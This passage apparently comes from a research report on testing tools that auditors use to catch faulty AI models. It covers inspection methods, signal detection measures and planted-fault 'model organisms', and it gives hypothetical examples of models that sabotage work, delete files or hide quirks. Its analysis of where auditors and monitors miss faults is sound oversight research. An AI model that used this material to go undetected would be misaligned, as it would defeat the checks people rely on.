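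Finally, the inspector proposes changes and records what each would make worse. Green and Blackwell compare this trade-off to heating a fixed quantity of gas, whose pressure rises if its volume is held constant. For example, a command that changes many items at once lowers viscosity, the effort needed to make a change, but users have to plan ahead to define the command correctly.

The result is a description, not a score. Some researchers have tried to add numbers. Green and Blackwell report that Yang and colleagues (1997) devised 18 benchmarks for visual programming languages, including

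$$D_1 = \frac{\text{sources of dependencies shown explicitly}}{\text{sources of dependencies in the system}}$$

If an accuracy figure depended on ten things and the results page showed four, $D_1$ would be 0.4. This measure is crude, because a trivial setting counts as much as one that could reverse the verdict. It also requires a complete list of dependencies, which HAL's developers, for example, did not have.

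### Five suspected faults in the comparison

The version of Inspect can affect the scores for A and B without the auditor noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* records a fix, released on 6 October 2026, for models run through Hugging Face's software. Before the fix, when Inspect handled requests for different models at the same time, it could use the first request's model and settings for the others. If the auditor had tested A and B together, some of B's answers could have come from A. This would have made the scores misleadingly similar, and the auditor could have concluded that B knew no more than A.

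Inspect could expose this by showing which model generated each answer, as long as it took the name from the component that ran the model and not from the request. It already identifies the model that served a request, at least for some providers, to calculate costs. Showing the name would make the display more crowded.

Smaller fixes can also change scores between versions. Until 31 October 2026, a blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the answer letters. Inspect can export a run's configuration so that someone can repeat the run, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* does not list the software version among the exported contents. An auditor who repeated A's test after an upgrade might attribute a changed score to the model. A comparison screen could list every difference in versions and settings between two runs, but auditors would soon ignore it if most differences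 were trivial.

The auditor has to decide before the run how much to record, which is a form of premature commitment. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and reply for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that produce an error. Suppose B's answers become strange after question 200. The auditor can read the conversation as Inspect recorded it, but not the exact request sent to the model. If a fault had garbled the later questions, the auditor might wrongly take the resulting low score as evidence that B is weak at chemistry.

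Inspect has an option to save every call, but to use it now, the auditor would have to run the test again. Inspect could instead save them all by default and let the auditor delete them after reading the results. This would take more storage, although recent changes to the log format have made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

Inspect's log file names also make errors easy, because by default they include the time, the task and an identifier, but not the model. The logs for A and B would look almost the same in a folder, and an auditor who swapped them while filling in a spreadsheet could report that B had less knowledge than A when it had more. Users can already add the model to the name with a setting. Including it by default would make the mistake visible, but might break scripts that expect the old names.

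Inspect also writes a log when a run fails or someone interrupts it. The UK AI Security Institute tells users to check a log's status before analysing it. An auditor who forgot might compare model A's 300 answers with model B's first 120 and conclude that B was weaker, when B's run had only stopped before the easier questions. Printing "120 of 300 questions" beside every average would show that the run was incomplete and take up little space.

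The visibility problem appears when the auditor wants to compare individual answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer*, a user can open one log after another from a menu, but the suggested way to compare runs is to write code. Suppose models A and B each answer 120 questions correctly, for a score of 40%. The auditor might conclude that they are equally dangerous, even if B correctly answered 30 questions about making nerve agents that A got wrong. A table of both models' answers to each question, with the questions where they differ first, would show this. It would also draw attention away from questions that both models answered correctly, even though those answers might be dangerous too.

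Viscosity matters when the auditor corrects scores by hand. Suppose the auditor reads B's 180 failures and finds 15 right answers that the scorer marked wrong because of their format. Correcting them raises B's score from 40% to 45%. Doing the same for A would mean reading another 180 answers, so the auditor leaves A at 40% and concludes that B knows more, even though A might have gained just as much.

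Inspect could let the auditor turn a correction into a rule and apply it to both logs, but this would also make it easier to adjust scores until they gave the expected verdict. Inspect keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why, so a reader can check individual edits. A results page that displayed "15 scores edited for B, 0 for A" would show the uneven treatment without making scores easier to change.

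### Asking users to apply the dimensions

An inspector may not know what people find difficult in daily work. Blackwell and Green (2000), in *A Cognitive Dimensions Questionnaire Optimised for Users*, therefore wrote a questionnaire that has users do the analysis. An earlier questionnaire by Kadoda and colleagues had included only the dimensions its designers thought relevant to one system. Blackwell and Green considered this especially risky when the person choosing the dimensions had also designed the system, since that person could overlook what mattered most to users.

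Their version covers all the dimensions and works for any tool. Users first describe their experience, the parts of the system, and the percentage of time they spend on searching and each of the original four activities. They then answer plainly worded questions about each dimension, which don't name it. For premature commitment, they say whether they can work in any order or have to make certain decisions first. For error-proneness, they report any "small slips that irritate you or make you feel stupid". A shorter page covers each sub-device.

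Blackwell and Green tried the questionnaire with 18 people, mostly programmers and musicians, who had never encountered cognitive dimensions. Ten completed it alone and eight in an interview. The musicians raised an average of 18.1 specific problems each and the programmers 9.9, partly because the interviews encouraged fuller answers. Five of the six people who reviewed the same music typesetting program reported that it was easy to click the wrong line of the staff and enter the wrong note. This agreement suggests that the questionnaire identifies real problems, though nobody compared the answers with observed mistakes.

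The musicians said little about inconsistency, perhaps because they regarded standard musical notation as fixed. Auditors who have used only one harness might similarly accept a single accuracy figure as the normal way to report a test. Users also can't report a dependency they have never noticed, such as the one behind HAL's ungraded episodes.

The questionnaire can still start a useful discussion. Two respondents belonged to a group that developed theorem-proving software. Its members had been sceptical about usability, partly because they thought that only developers used such software and could improve it as they wished. Although few members ever completed the questionnaire, it led the group to hold a special meeting. Many safety evaluators also build their own tools and could easily take the same view.

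### Walking through a task

A cognitive walkthrough follows a user's actions in order. The inspector chooses a realistic task, writes down the correct sequence of actions and imagines someone attempting it for the first time. In a common version of the method, the inspector asks four questions at each action:

1. Will the user be trying to achieve the right effect?
2. Will the user notice that the correct action is available?
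3. Will the user connect that action with the effect they want?
4. After the action, will the user see that it worked?

If the answer to any question is no, the inspector writes down why and records a suspected fault.

Suppose the auditor wants to use code to correct one of B's wrongly marked answers in Inspect. The auditor has to load the log, call a function named "edit_score" and then call another function to write the log back to disk. At the second action, the auditor probably knows what to do and gets clear feedback, because Inspect recalculates the average by default. But this feedback makes the third action easy to miss. The answer to the first question is no for that action, because the new average is already there and the auditor may not realise that the change exists only in the computer's memory.

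The auditor could then put the corrected score in the verdict, but a colleague who opened the saved log would see the old one. If the colleague used the old score to decide on safeguards, they might underestimate B. A warning about unsaved edits would expose the problem, but it would also interrupt people trying out corrections they did not intend to keep.

A walkthrough is good at finding places where someone gets stuck or stops too early, but it is less useful when every step succeeds and the result is still wrong. For example, an auditor could have completed each action correctly while Inspect was using A to answer questions meant for B. The inspector also has to choose the tasks and know the correct sequence of actions for each, whereas auditors often explore without a set sequence.

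### Several inspectors and one merged list

In a heuristic evaluation, several inspectors check an interface against a short list of general principles, such as preventing errors and keeping users informed about what the system is doing. Each inspector notes where the interface breaks a principle and how serious the problem seems. They work separately so that they don't influence one another, then merge their lists and remove duplicates.

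An inspector might notice that Inspect's log viewer marks some answers as incorrect when the "Answer" column is blank. The UK AI Security Institute advises users to open these cases and check whether the scorer missed a right answer. The inspector might suggest counting blank answers separately, so that an auditor would not take 20 unreadable answers as evidence that B lacked the knowledge being tested.

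Green and Blackwell consider heuristic evaluation quick and helpful for finding problems such as poor screen design and badly worded text. But they think it is seriously limited because it cannot consider the underlying structure of the information. They were promoting a rival method, but hidden dependencies support their point. An inspector might find nothing wrong with the results page for A and B, because the page does not show that the score depends on the version of Inspect.

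Individual inspectors miss a lot. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (1990), Nielsen and Molich reported four experiments in which single inspectors found between 20% and 51% of the known problems. Merging the lists of three to five inspectors gave much better results. If each of $n$ inspectors has a probability $p$ of noticing a particular fault, and they work independently, the probability that at least one notices it is

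$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Five inspectors have an 83% chance of finding the fault when $p = 0.3$, but only a 23% chance when $p = 0.05$. Adding inspectors therefore helps most with faults that are already fairly easy to see. The formula overestimates this chance if the inspectors share a blind spot, such as never having worked with a fault in scoring code.

Inspectors also disagree about which problems a tool has. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed 11 studies of heuristic evaluations, cognitive walkthroughs and tests in which users thought aloud. Of the problems that at least one of two evaluators reported, both reported an average of 5% to 65%, depending on the study. Evaluators disagreed even when they watched real users, because they still had to decide what counted as a problem.

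False alarms are harder to count. Researchers usually treat a suspected fault on an inspector's list as a false alarm if it troubles nobody in a user test. But a test with ten people can easily miss a rare mistake, which could still cause a dangerous model to pass an audit. Fixing every suspected fault would waste effort and clutter the tool with warnings, though, so an inspector's list is best used to decide what to test first.

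### Two recent uses

*SuperProvenanceWidgets* (Verma, Odak and Narechania, 2026) describes a software library that its developers inspected themselves. The library records how people use sliders, menus and other controls, and displays this history on a timeline. It also marks controls that nobody has touched. An auditor could benefit from a similar display of settings left at their defaults, but the published uses of the library are imagined scenarios, not tests with users.

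The self-assessment is three short paragraphs on how easy the library is for other developers to use, covering consistency, viscosity and the range of abstraction levels. Verma and colleagues concluded that the components behave consistently and that the lower-level parts take more work, which they presented as a choice for developers. They did not assess hidden dependencies, error-proneness, premature commitment or visibility. They did acknowledge, in a separate discussion of limitations, that hundreds of rapid interactions could clutter the timeline, which is a visibility problem.

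A more informative study, *How Wrangling Tools Shape Wrangling* (He, Rezig and colleagues, 2026), combined a similar analysis with observations of people at work. The researchers recruited 40 freelancers with an average of 5.5 years' experience of preparing data. Each cleaned two messy datasets, one of video games and one of used cars, with one of four tools: the spreadsheet Excel, the programming notebook Jupyter, ChatGPT, or OpenRefine, a program made for cleaning data. The researchers recorded their screens and asked them to think aloud, then analysed the sessions using the Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems, a framework closely related to cognitive dimensions.

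The observations showed how faults affected people's decisions. One experienced user, working in Excel, filled in missing values in a new column, then deleted the original. The new column stopped working because its formula had a hidden dependency on the deleted one. The user gave up on the repair and deleted every column with missing values.

Users got little or no warning of other mistakes. Five OpenRefine users tried to use number filters on columns that looked numeric but weren't. The program rarely blocked such mistakes and might just show an empty chart. Two users thought filtering the display had removed rows from the data. Some Jupyter users also confused a view of the data with the data itself, but no Excel users did. An auditor could make the same mistake by filtering a list of transcripts and assuming the average score now covered only the visible ones.

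No tool consistently produced better data. He and colleagues compared the results with several reasonable versions they had prepared, and on the first dataset, only a few users of each tool came close. They concluded that tools influence people's strategies but do not determine the outcome. The groups were small, people could get outside help, including from AI, and the researchers made no statistical claims about which tool was better. They also used the dimensions to interpret behaviour they had already recorded, so the study does not show how well inspecting the tools beforehand would have predicted that behaviour.

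### When designers inspect their own tools

Designers have one advantage as inspectors because few people know a tool better, and Green and Blackwell warn that even a rough analysis requires close familiarity with it. Self-assessment can also uncover faults. When Yang and colleagues applied their benchmarks to programming languages, they found usability problems they had overlooked, which encouraged them to redesign the languages.

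But a designer who knows that two settings are linked may not notice that the screen doesn't show this. If the link is between the designer's code and someone else's, as in HAL, the designer may not know about it either. Designers also have an interest in the result and can choose the dimensions on which their tool does well, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody can tell from a short favourable assessment whether the tool has few faults or the inspection was superficial.

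Developers of auditing tools could reduce these problems by having outsiders assess the tool on every dimension before the designers give their opinion. At least one outsider should have used a competing tool, because someone who has seen two models' answers side by side is more likely to notice when a viewer can't show them that way. The designers could then correct misunderstandings and add links that only they know about. Publishing both groups' lists of faults, including those the designers decided not to fix, would let auditors see where the groups disagreed.

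## Measuring auditors' errors when the answer is known

Inspecting a tool produces a list of suspected faults. To find out whether those faults cause wrong verdicts, researchers need to give auditors models whose condition the researchers already know, let the auditors use the tool on only some of the models, and count the mistakes they make with and without it.

Suppose the developers of a transcript viewer add a panel in which a judge model summarises the most suspicious passages, hoping to help auditors recognise models that sabotage their users' work. The panel might do that, or it might just make every model look suspicious.

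### Setting up the test

The developers need some models that have the fault and some that don't. If every model were faulty, an auditor who called them all faulty would get a perfect score. The developers also need verdicts from auditors working without the panel, a comparison that Kaur and colleagues' first study lacked.

Researchers should randomly assign which models each auditor judges with the panel. If auditors could choose, they might open it only for difficult models, and the panel would then seem to cause mistakes that were due to the models' difficulty. Ideally, each auditor judges some models with the panel and others without it, in random order, and each model appears equally often in both conditions. Differences in auditors' skill then affect both conditions alike.

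For each model, the auditor gives a verdict, a probability that the model is faulty and a description of the suspected fault. The description matters because an auditor can flag the right model for the wrong reason, as Taylor and colleagues' blue team partly did with Oak. Someone who doesn't know whether the auditor had the panel should compare the description with the real fault, because a scorer who knew and liked the panel might mark its users' descriptions too generously.

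Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blinded test with an AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. Some copies, for example, underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. The auditor could only ask for a model's predictions. Liu and Yang fixed the answer key and the scoring rules before the first run, and a program did all the scoring. It counted an affected group as found only if at least half of all the patients in either the reported group or the real one were in both.

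Liu and Yang reviewed their plan before the first run and amended seven points. Two of the changes fixed problems that could have spoiled the results without anyone noticing. The first was that when a call to the auditor's tool failed, the error message exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. The second was that one flaw reversed the effect of a risk factor that barely mattered in the clean model, so there was practically nothing to find.

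The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. Liu and Yang later found that most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count as faults, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers define a fault.

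Auditors' errors are harder to measure on language models because nobody has a complete list of the models' faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench on a model without removing its existing quirks, so an agent could find a real problem that was missing from the answer key. A "sound" model in such a test is one without the planted fault. The researchers should read the descriptions that come with false alarms, in case an auditor has found a real problem.

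### Better detection or more suspicion

Suppose the developers collect verdicts on 20 faulty and 20 sound models in each condition.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged (hits) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Sound models flagged (false alarms) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| Correct verdicts out of 40 | 28 | 28 |

If they reported only the hits, the panel would look like a clear success. Signal detection theory separates an auditor's ability to tell faulty models from sound ones from the auditor's readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that each model arouses some amount of suspicion, that faulty models arouse more on average, and that the auditor flags a model when suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

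$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.6)$ is 0.253 and $z(0.8)$ is 0.842, while $z(0.4)$ is −0.253 and $z(0.2)$ is −0.842. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the auditor's average suspicion of faulty models and of sound ones. The criterion, $c$, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. A positive $c$ means the auditor is reluctant to raise an alarm.

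Auditors' $d'$ is about 1.10 both without the panel (0.253 − (−0.842)) and with it (0.842 − (−0.253)), but their criterion moves from +0.29 to −0.29. In these results, the panel made auditors more likely to raise an alarm but no better at telling faulty models from sound ones, an effect the developers could have achieved by telling auditors to be more suspicious.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common faulty models are. Half of the models in this test were faulty, but the share in practice might be only 5%. In that case, among 1,000 models, auditors without the panel would flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so about 14% of their alarms would be correct. With the panel, they would flag 40 faulty models and 380 sound ones, and the share of correct alarms would fall to about 10%. By being more suspicious, they would catch 10 more faulty models but raise 190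 more false alarms. An organisation might accept 19 more false alarms for each additional faulty model caught if missing one could do enormous harm, but its auditors would have to investigate them all.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern with 290 members of the public. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, either alone or with help from an AI whose advice was right 70% of the time. The threshold $c$ was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. It was roughly unchanged for people who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI's help had no significant effect on $d'$ or overall accuracy.

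People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge made no difference to the criterion. This suggests an expert auditor's criterion might shift too, although none of the participants was an auditor. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but participants were very reluctant to report a theme to begin with, so a lower criterion wasn't necessarily worse. Each person also judged only ten puzzles in each of two phases, too few to measure an individual's $d'$ precisely.

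Researchers can use the same formulas to measure whether auditors follow a tool too readily. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal and incorrect advice as the noise. An auditor who accepts 90% of a judge model's correct warnings and 80% of its incorrect ones has a $d'$ of 0.44 and a $c$ of −1.06. The low $d'$ means the auditor can barely tell correct warnings from incorrect ones, and the negative $c$ means the auditor is biased towards accepting both.

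The formulas give no finite result when an auditor flags every faulty model, because $z(1)$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flagged models and 1 to the total, separately for faulty and sound models. With only four models of each kind, a perfect auditor then gets proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 and a $d'$ of 2.56, the highest possible score. The formulas also assume that the auditor's suspicion varies as much among faulty models as among sound ones. If some faults are blatant and others subtle, $d'$ can change even when only the auditor's threshold for flagging a model has changed.

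Stated probabilities help with this problem because researchers can calculate the error rates at every threshold. They often summarise the result as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

An auditor is well calibrated if, among the models to which they give a 70% chance of being faulty, about 70% are. Calibration matters because a decision-maker may treat "90% sure" very differently from "60% sure". The Brier score measures the error in such estimates:

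$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that model $i$ is faulty, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an auditor gives each of ten models a 90% chance of being faulty, and six of them are. The estimates for the six faulty models contribute 0.01 each and those for the other four contribute 0.81 each, so the score is 3.3/10, or 0.33. Answering 60% every time would have scored 0.24. The auditor's overconfidence made the score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by expressing no opinion and answering 50% every time.

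The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' game did even worse. Its estimates for the five models had a Brier score of 0.63 after the first phase and 0.45 after the second. But the game's rules rewarded extreme answers. Paying or ranking auditors by Brier score would avoid this, because auditors get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs.

An auditor can get a good Brier score without being able to find faults. If 5% of models are faulty, an auditor who answers "5%" for every model without examining any is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.05. Researchers should therefore compare an auditor's Brier score with the score this strategy would get, and also report $d'$ or the AUROC.

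### What users' ratings leave out

Asking users what they think of a tool is much easier than measuring their errors. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that displays a language model's internal activity, including graphs of its features, and has a second model explain each display in words. To evaluate ELIA, Eidt and Feldhus recruited 18 computer science undergraduates, who rated its three pages for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

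The ratings helped identify displays that confused people. A heat map of influential words got the lowest score for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5, while a three-dimensional plot got 5 out of 5 for clarity. But a plausibility rating can't show whether an explanation is true. In an automatic check of explanations for one kind of heat map, 59 of 68 claims passed. If the other nine sounded equally reasonable, students had little reason to doubt them.

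Novices averaged 0.95 out of 1 on the questions, and experts averaged 1.00. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, with a *p*-value of 0.23) and suggest that ELIA reduced barriers for beginners. But the questions may have been too easy for experience to make much difference to the scores. With only 18 people, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

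Eidt and Feldhus describe no group that answered the questions without ELIA or with a simpler display, so we can't tell from the scores how much the tool helped. They could have learned more by giving some students an explanation that belonged to a different prompt. If those students had found it just as plausible, the high ratings would have been weak evidence that users can recognise a wrong explanation.

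### Finding where the wrong inference began

Researchers can use think-aloud sessions to study why an auditor reached a wrong verdict, which even a well-designed score doesn't show. The auditor describes what they are looking at and thinking as they work, while a researcher records the screen and says little beyond asking them to keep talking. Since the researcher knows what is wrong with the model, they can search the recording for the auditor's first false statement and see what was on the screen at that moment.

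For example, two auditors might both approve a model that deletes its users' files. One reads the panel's summary, which doesn't mention the deletions, and decides not to open the transcript. The other opens the transcript and sees a deletion, but assumes the user asked for it because the viewer has collapsed the user's instructions. Both would be scored as misses, but the developers need to fix the summary in the first case and the transcript display in the second. In Naqvi and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, some experts similarly noticed a suspicious pattern but blamed the explanation tool for it.

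Auditors who talk through their work can't mention a link they never noticed, so researchers have to look for omissions as well as mistaken remarks. Talking also slows auditors down and may make them more careful, so researchers should keep these sessions separate from the trials they use to measure accuracy. Researchers must also avoid helping the auditors. ELIA's users often relied on the facilitator for context that they wouldn't have when working alone.

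In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches an auditor do real work at their own desk, asks about each step and checks their interpretation with the auditor. Nobody knows the right verdict in a real audit, so this method can't measure errors, but it can show what a laboratory test has left out. For example, the auditor may copy scores into a spreadsheet without the warnings beside them, or read only the summaries because a release meeting starts in an hour. Researchers can then include the spreadsheet or the deadline in their experiment. AI companies may not let outsiders watch confidential audits, and auditors may be less frank if the observer is a colleague who reports to their manager.

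### Few auditors and many repeated measurements

Few people are qualified to audit advanced AI models, and most are busy, so suppose the developers recruit only ten. Each auditor judges two faulty and two sound models with the panel, and the same number of each without it. This gives 40 verdicts per condition, as in the worked example.

The figures below are the study's approximate chances of detecting an improvement if auditors are right 70% of the time without the panel. They are calculated at the usual 5% significance level, treating every verdict as independent.

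| Correct verdicts with the panel | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 89% |

With ten auditors, the developers could therefore detect a large improvement but would probably miss a smaller but still useful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, they would need about 290 verdicts in each condition, or 73 auditors each doing the same amount of work.

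For the same reason, the worked example is less conclusive than it looked. The panel's estimated effect on $d'$ was zero, but with so few verdicts the 95% interval is about −1.2 to +1.2, so the panel could have greatly helped or harmed auditors' ability to tell faulty models from sound ones. Even the large shift in $c$ is only borderline statistically significant.

Small studies are much better at discovering mistakes than at measuring how often they happen. If 30% of auditors would misread a display, there is a 97% chance that at least one in a study of ten will. If only 5% would, the chance is 40%. If none of the ten makes a particular mistake, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

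Repeated verdicts also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. A careless auditor will make several mistakes, and a well-hidden fault will fool several auditors. Liu and Yang use a standard formula for the effective number of observations:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts, $m$ is the number in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts in the same cluster. The AI auditor examined each flawed model three times, and the three runs always agreed, so $\rho$ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as 24 independent runs. The 95% interval for its success rate ran from 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 88% to 99%.

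If ten auditors give eight verdicts each, and verdicts from the same auditor have a correlation of 0.2, the 80 verdicts estimate how often auditors are right about as precisely as 33 independent verdicts would. Less precision is lost when comparing the two conditions, because each auditor works in both and differences in general skill largely cancel out. Differences between auditors still reduce precision if the panel helps some of them much more than others.

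The analysis also has to allow for clustering by model. If all ten auditors judged the same eight models, recruiting more auditors would make the estimate for those eight more precise but wouldn't show whether the panel helps with other models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.59 from 104 audits by 25 people, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.77 that allows for variation between auditors and between experiments.

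Auditors also learn during a study. After the panel has drawn an auditor's attention to deleted files, they may look for deletions in the next model even without the panel, which would hide some of its benefit. Randomizing the order of the conditions spreads the effect of practice evenly across them but doesn't remove this carry-over. A practice session and withholding the answers until the end both help. If carry-over is likely to be strong, it may be better to give each auditor only one condition, though the study will then need more people.

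Once auditors know what is wrong with a model, they can't be tested on it again, and they may tell their colleagues. New models with the same fault only partly solve this, because an auditor who has seen one will recognise the others. Researchers therefore need to keep some models secret for later studies, including studies of tools that have since been repaired.

### Agents in place of people

An investigator agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can audit the same model repeatedly with different tools. It is also fast enough that researchers can run hundreds of audits to compare versions of a tool, which they could not do with ten people. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 16 minutes to audit one of Liu and Yang's models.

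But a hundred runs of one agent are not equivalent to a hundred auditors. Liu and Yang's repeated runs agreed perfectly, which suggests that more runs would mostly have repeated the same successes and the same failure. Agents built on models from several companies would vary more, though those models may share some weaknesses.

An agent's readiness to raise an alarm can also depend heavily on its instructions. In an experiment reported in *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. It didn't change in the other 24, where the models gave nearly the same answer to every text. Averaged over all 72, the criterion changed by 1.19 and $d'$ by only 0.14. A single sentence in the prompt had about twice as much effect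 on the criterion as the panel did in the worked example. Anyone using agents to compare tools should keep that sentence the same throughout, then repeat the comparison with a different one.

Agents also read a tool's output as text and in bulk, so a tired person looking at the same material on a screen may miss a fault that the agents find.

Agents are therefore most useful before the human study. They can expose leaks in the blinding, identify models that are too easy or impossible to audit, and help rule out versions of the tool that omit important information. The developers can then save their few human auditors for the remaining versions. Testing agents and people on the same models would show whether a tool that helps one also helps the other. Until researchers have done this for several tools, a better agent score is weak evidence that a tool will help people.

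### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these measurements depend on the models tested, because a planted fault that is unusually easy to find makes a tool look better than it is. Szablewski and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but it was much harder to find from their activations. A tool that answers questions about activations in ordinary language identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly to have it. One possible reason is that the direct training used unnatural text, which left traces that training on the outputs did not pass on.

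Training a model to have a fault can also damage its other abilities, which makes the fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On average, the models kept only 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Some had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor who questioned them would learn less than from a normal model. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a method that translates activations into words revealed more about the planted quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

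Since the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct for them by assuming that real faults are always somewhat harder to find. Mixing ordinary text into the training data doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Szablewski and colleagues tried it in eight comparisons, the quirk became easier to find in two, harder in two and about the same in four.

Researchers can at least check for obvious damage before the test begins. *How to train your model organism* recommends confirming that the fault appears only when it should, then comparing the model's knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations with the original's. Averaging the altered model's weights with the original's can repair some of the damage but may weaken the fault. The models without the fault should also go through similar training that teaches them a harmless habit, because otherwise auditors may only be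 detecting that a model has been altered.

Natural faults avoid these problems, but researchers have to establish the right answer themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used their edited prompts to do this. They counted a proposed cause as real if editing it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2, so researchers could build a large test with this method.

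Such a test covers only behaviours that changing the prompt can switch on or off. It leaves out the questions where auditors most need help from interpretability tools, such as whether a model behaved well because it secretly recognised a test. Knowing why a model misread a function also doesn't show whether the model as a whole is safe, so these cases can't replace tests in which auditors must pass or fail a model.

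A tool that helps with both planted and natural faults is more likely to help in a real audit than one that has passed only one kind of test. Researchers should plant faults with several training methods and report the results for each method separately, because an overall average could hide that a tool helps auditors only with models trained in one way.

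## Interface changes meant to prevent errors

Once developers know how a display misleads people, they can change what it shows or what users must do before reaching a verdict. Researchers have tested several of these changes on lay participants, veterinary radiologists and forensic examiners. None of the experiments below used a transcript viewer or a feature display, so the versions for AI auditors' tools are proposals.

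People can over-rely on a machine by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. An interface change that only makes them more suspicious reduces the first error but increases the second.

### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation that gives only reasons for an answer leaves the reader with nothing to weigh against it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge an AI's answers more accurately when they also see arguments against those answers. They recruited high school graduates online and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person saw eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

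The researchers chose problems that most people in the study could not solve, so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

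| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues say that only this group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw no explanation. But by their own figures, the groups that saw summaries or full traces did too, though the margin for full traces was very small. Palod and colleagues also conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but by their measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

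Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, separately from how readily they accept answers. It was about 0.16 for people who saw the answer alone, 0.54 for those who saw arguments on both sides and 0.57 for those who saw the full trace. The last two groups were therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but those who saw the trace accepted answers more readily. Those who saw both sides were more cautious and so rejected more of the right answers, 32.3% compared with 25.0%.

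All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point gain in accuracy from showing both sides has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +16 points, even assuming every judgement is independent.

Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. The next table gives the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets.

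| Shown with the answer | "I know it" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Argument for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |

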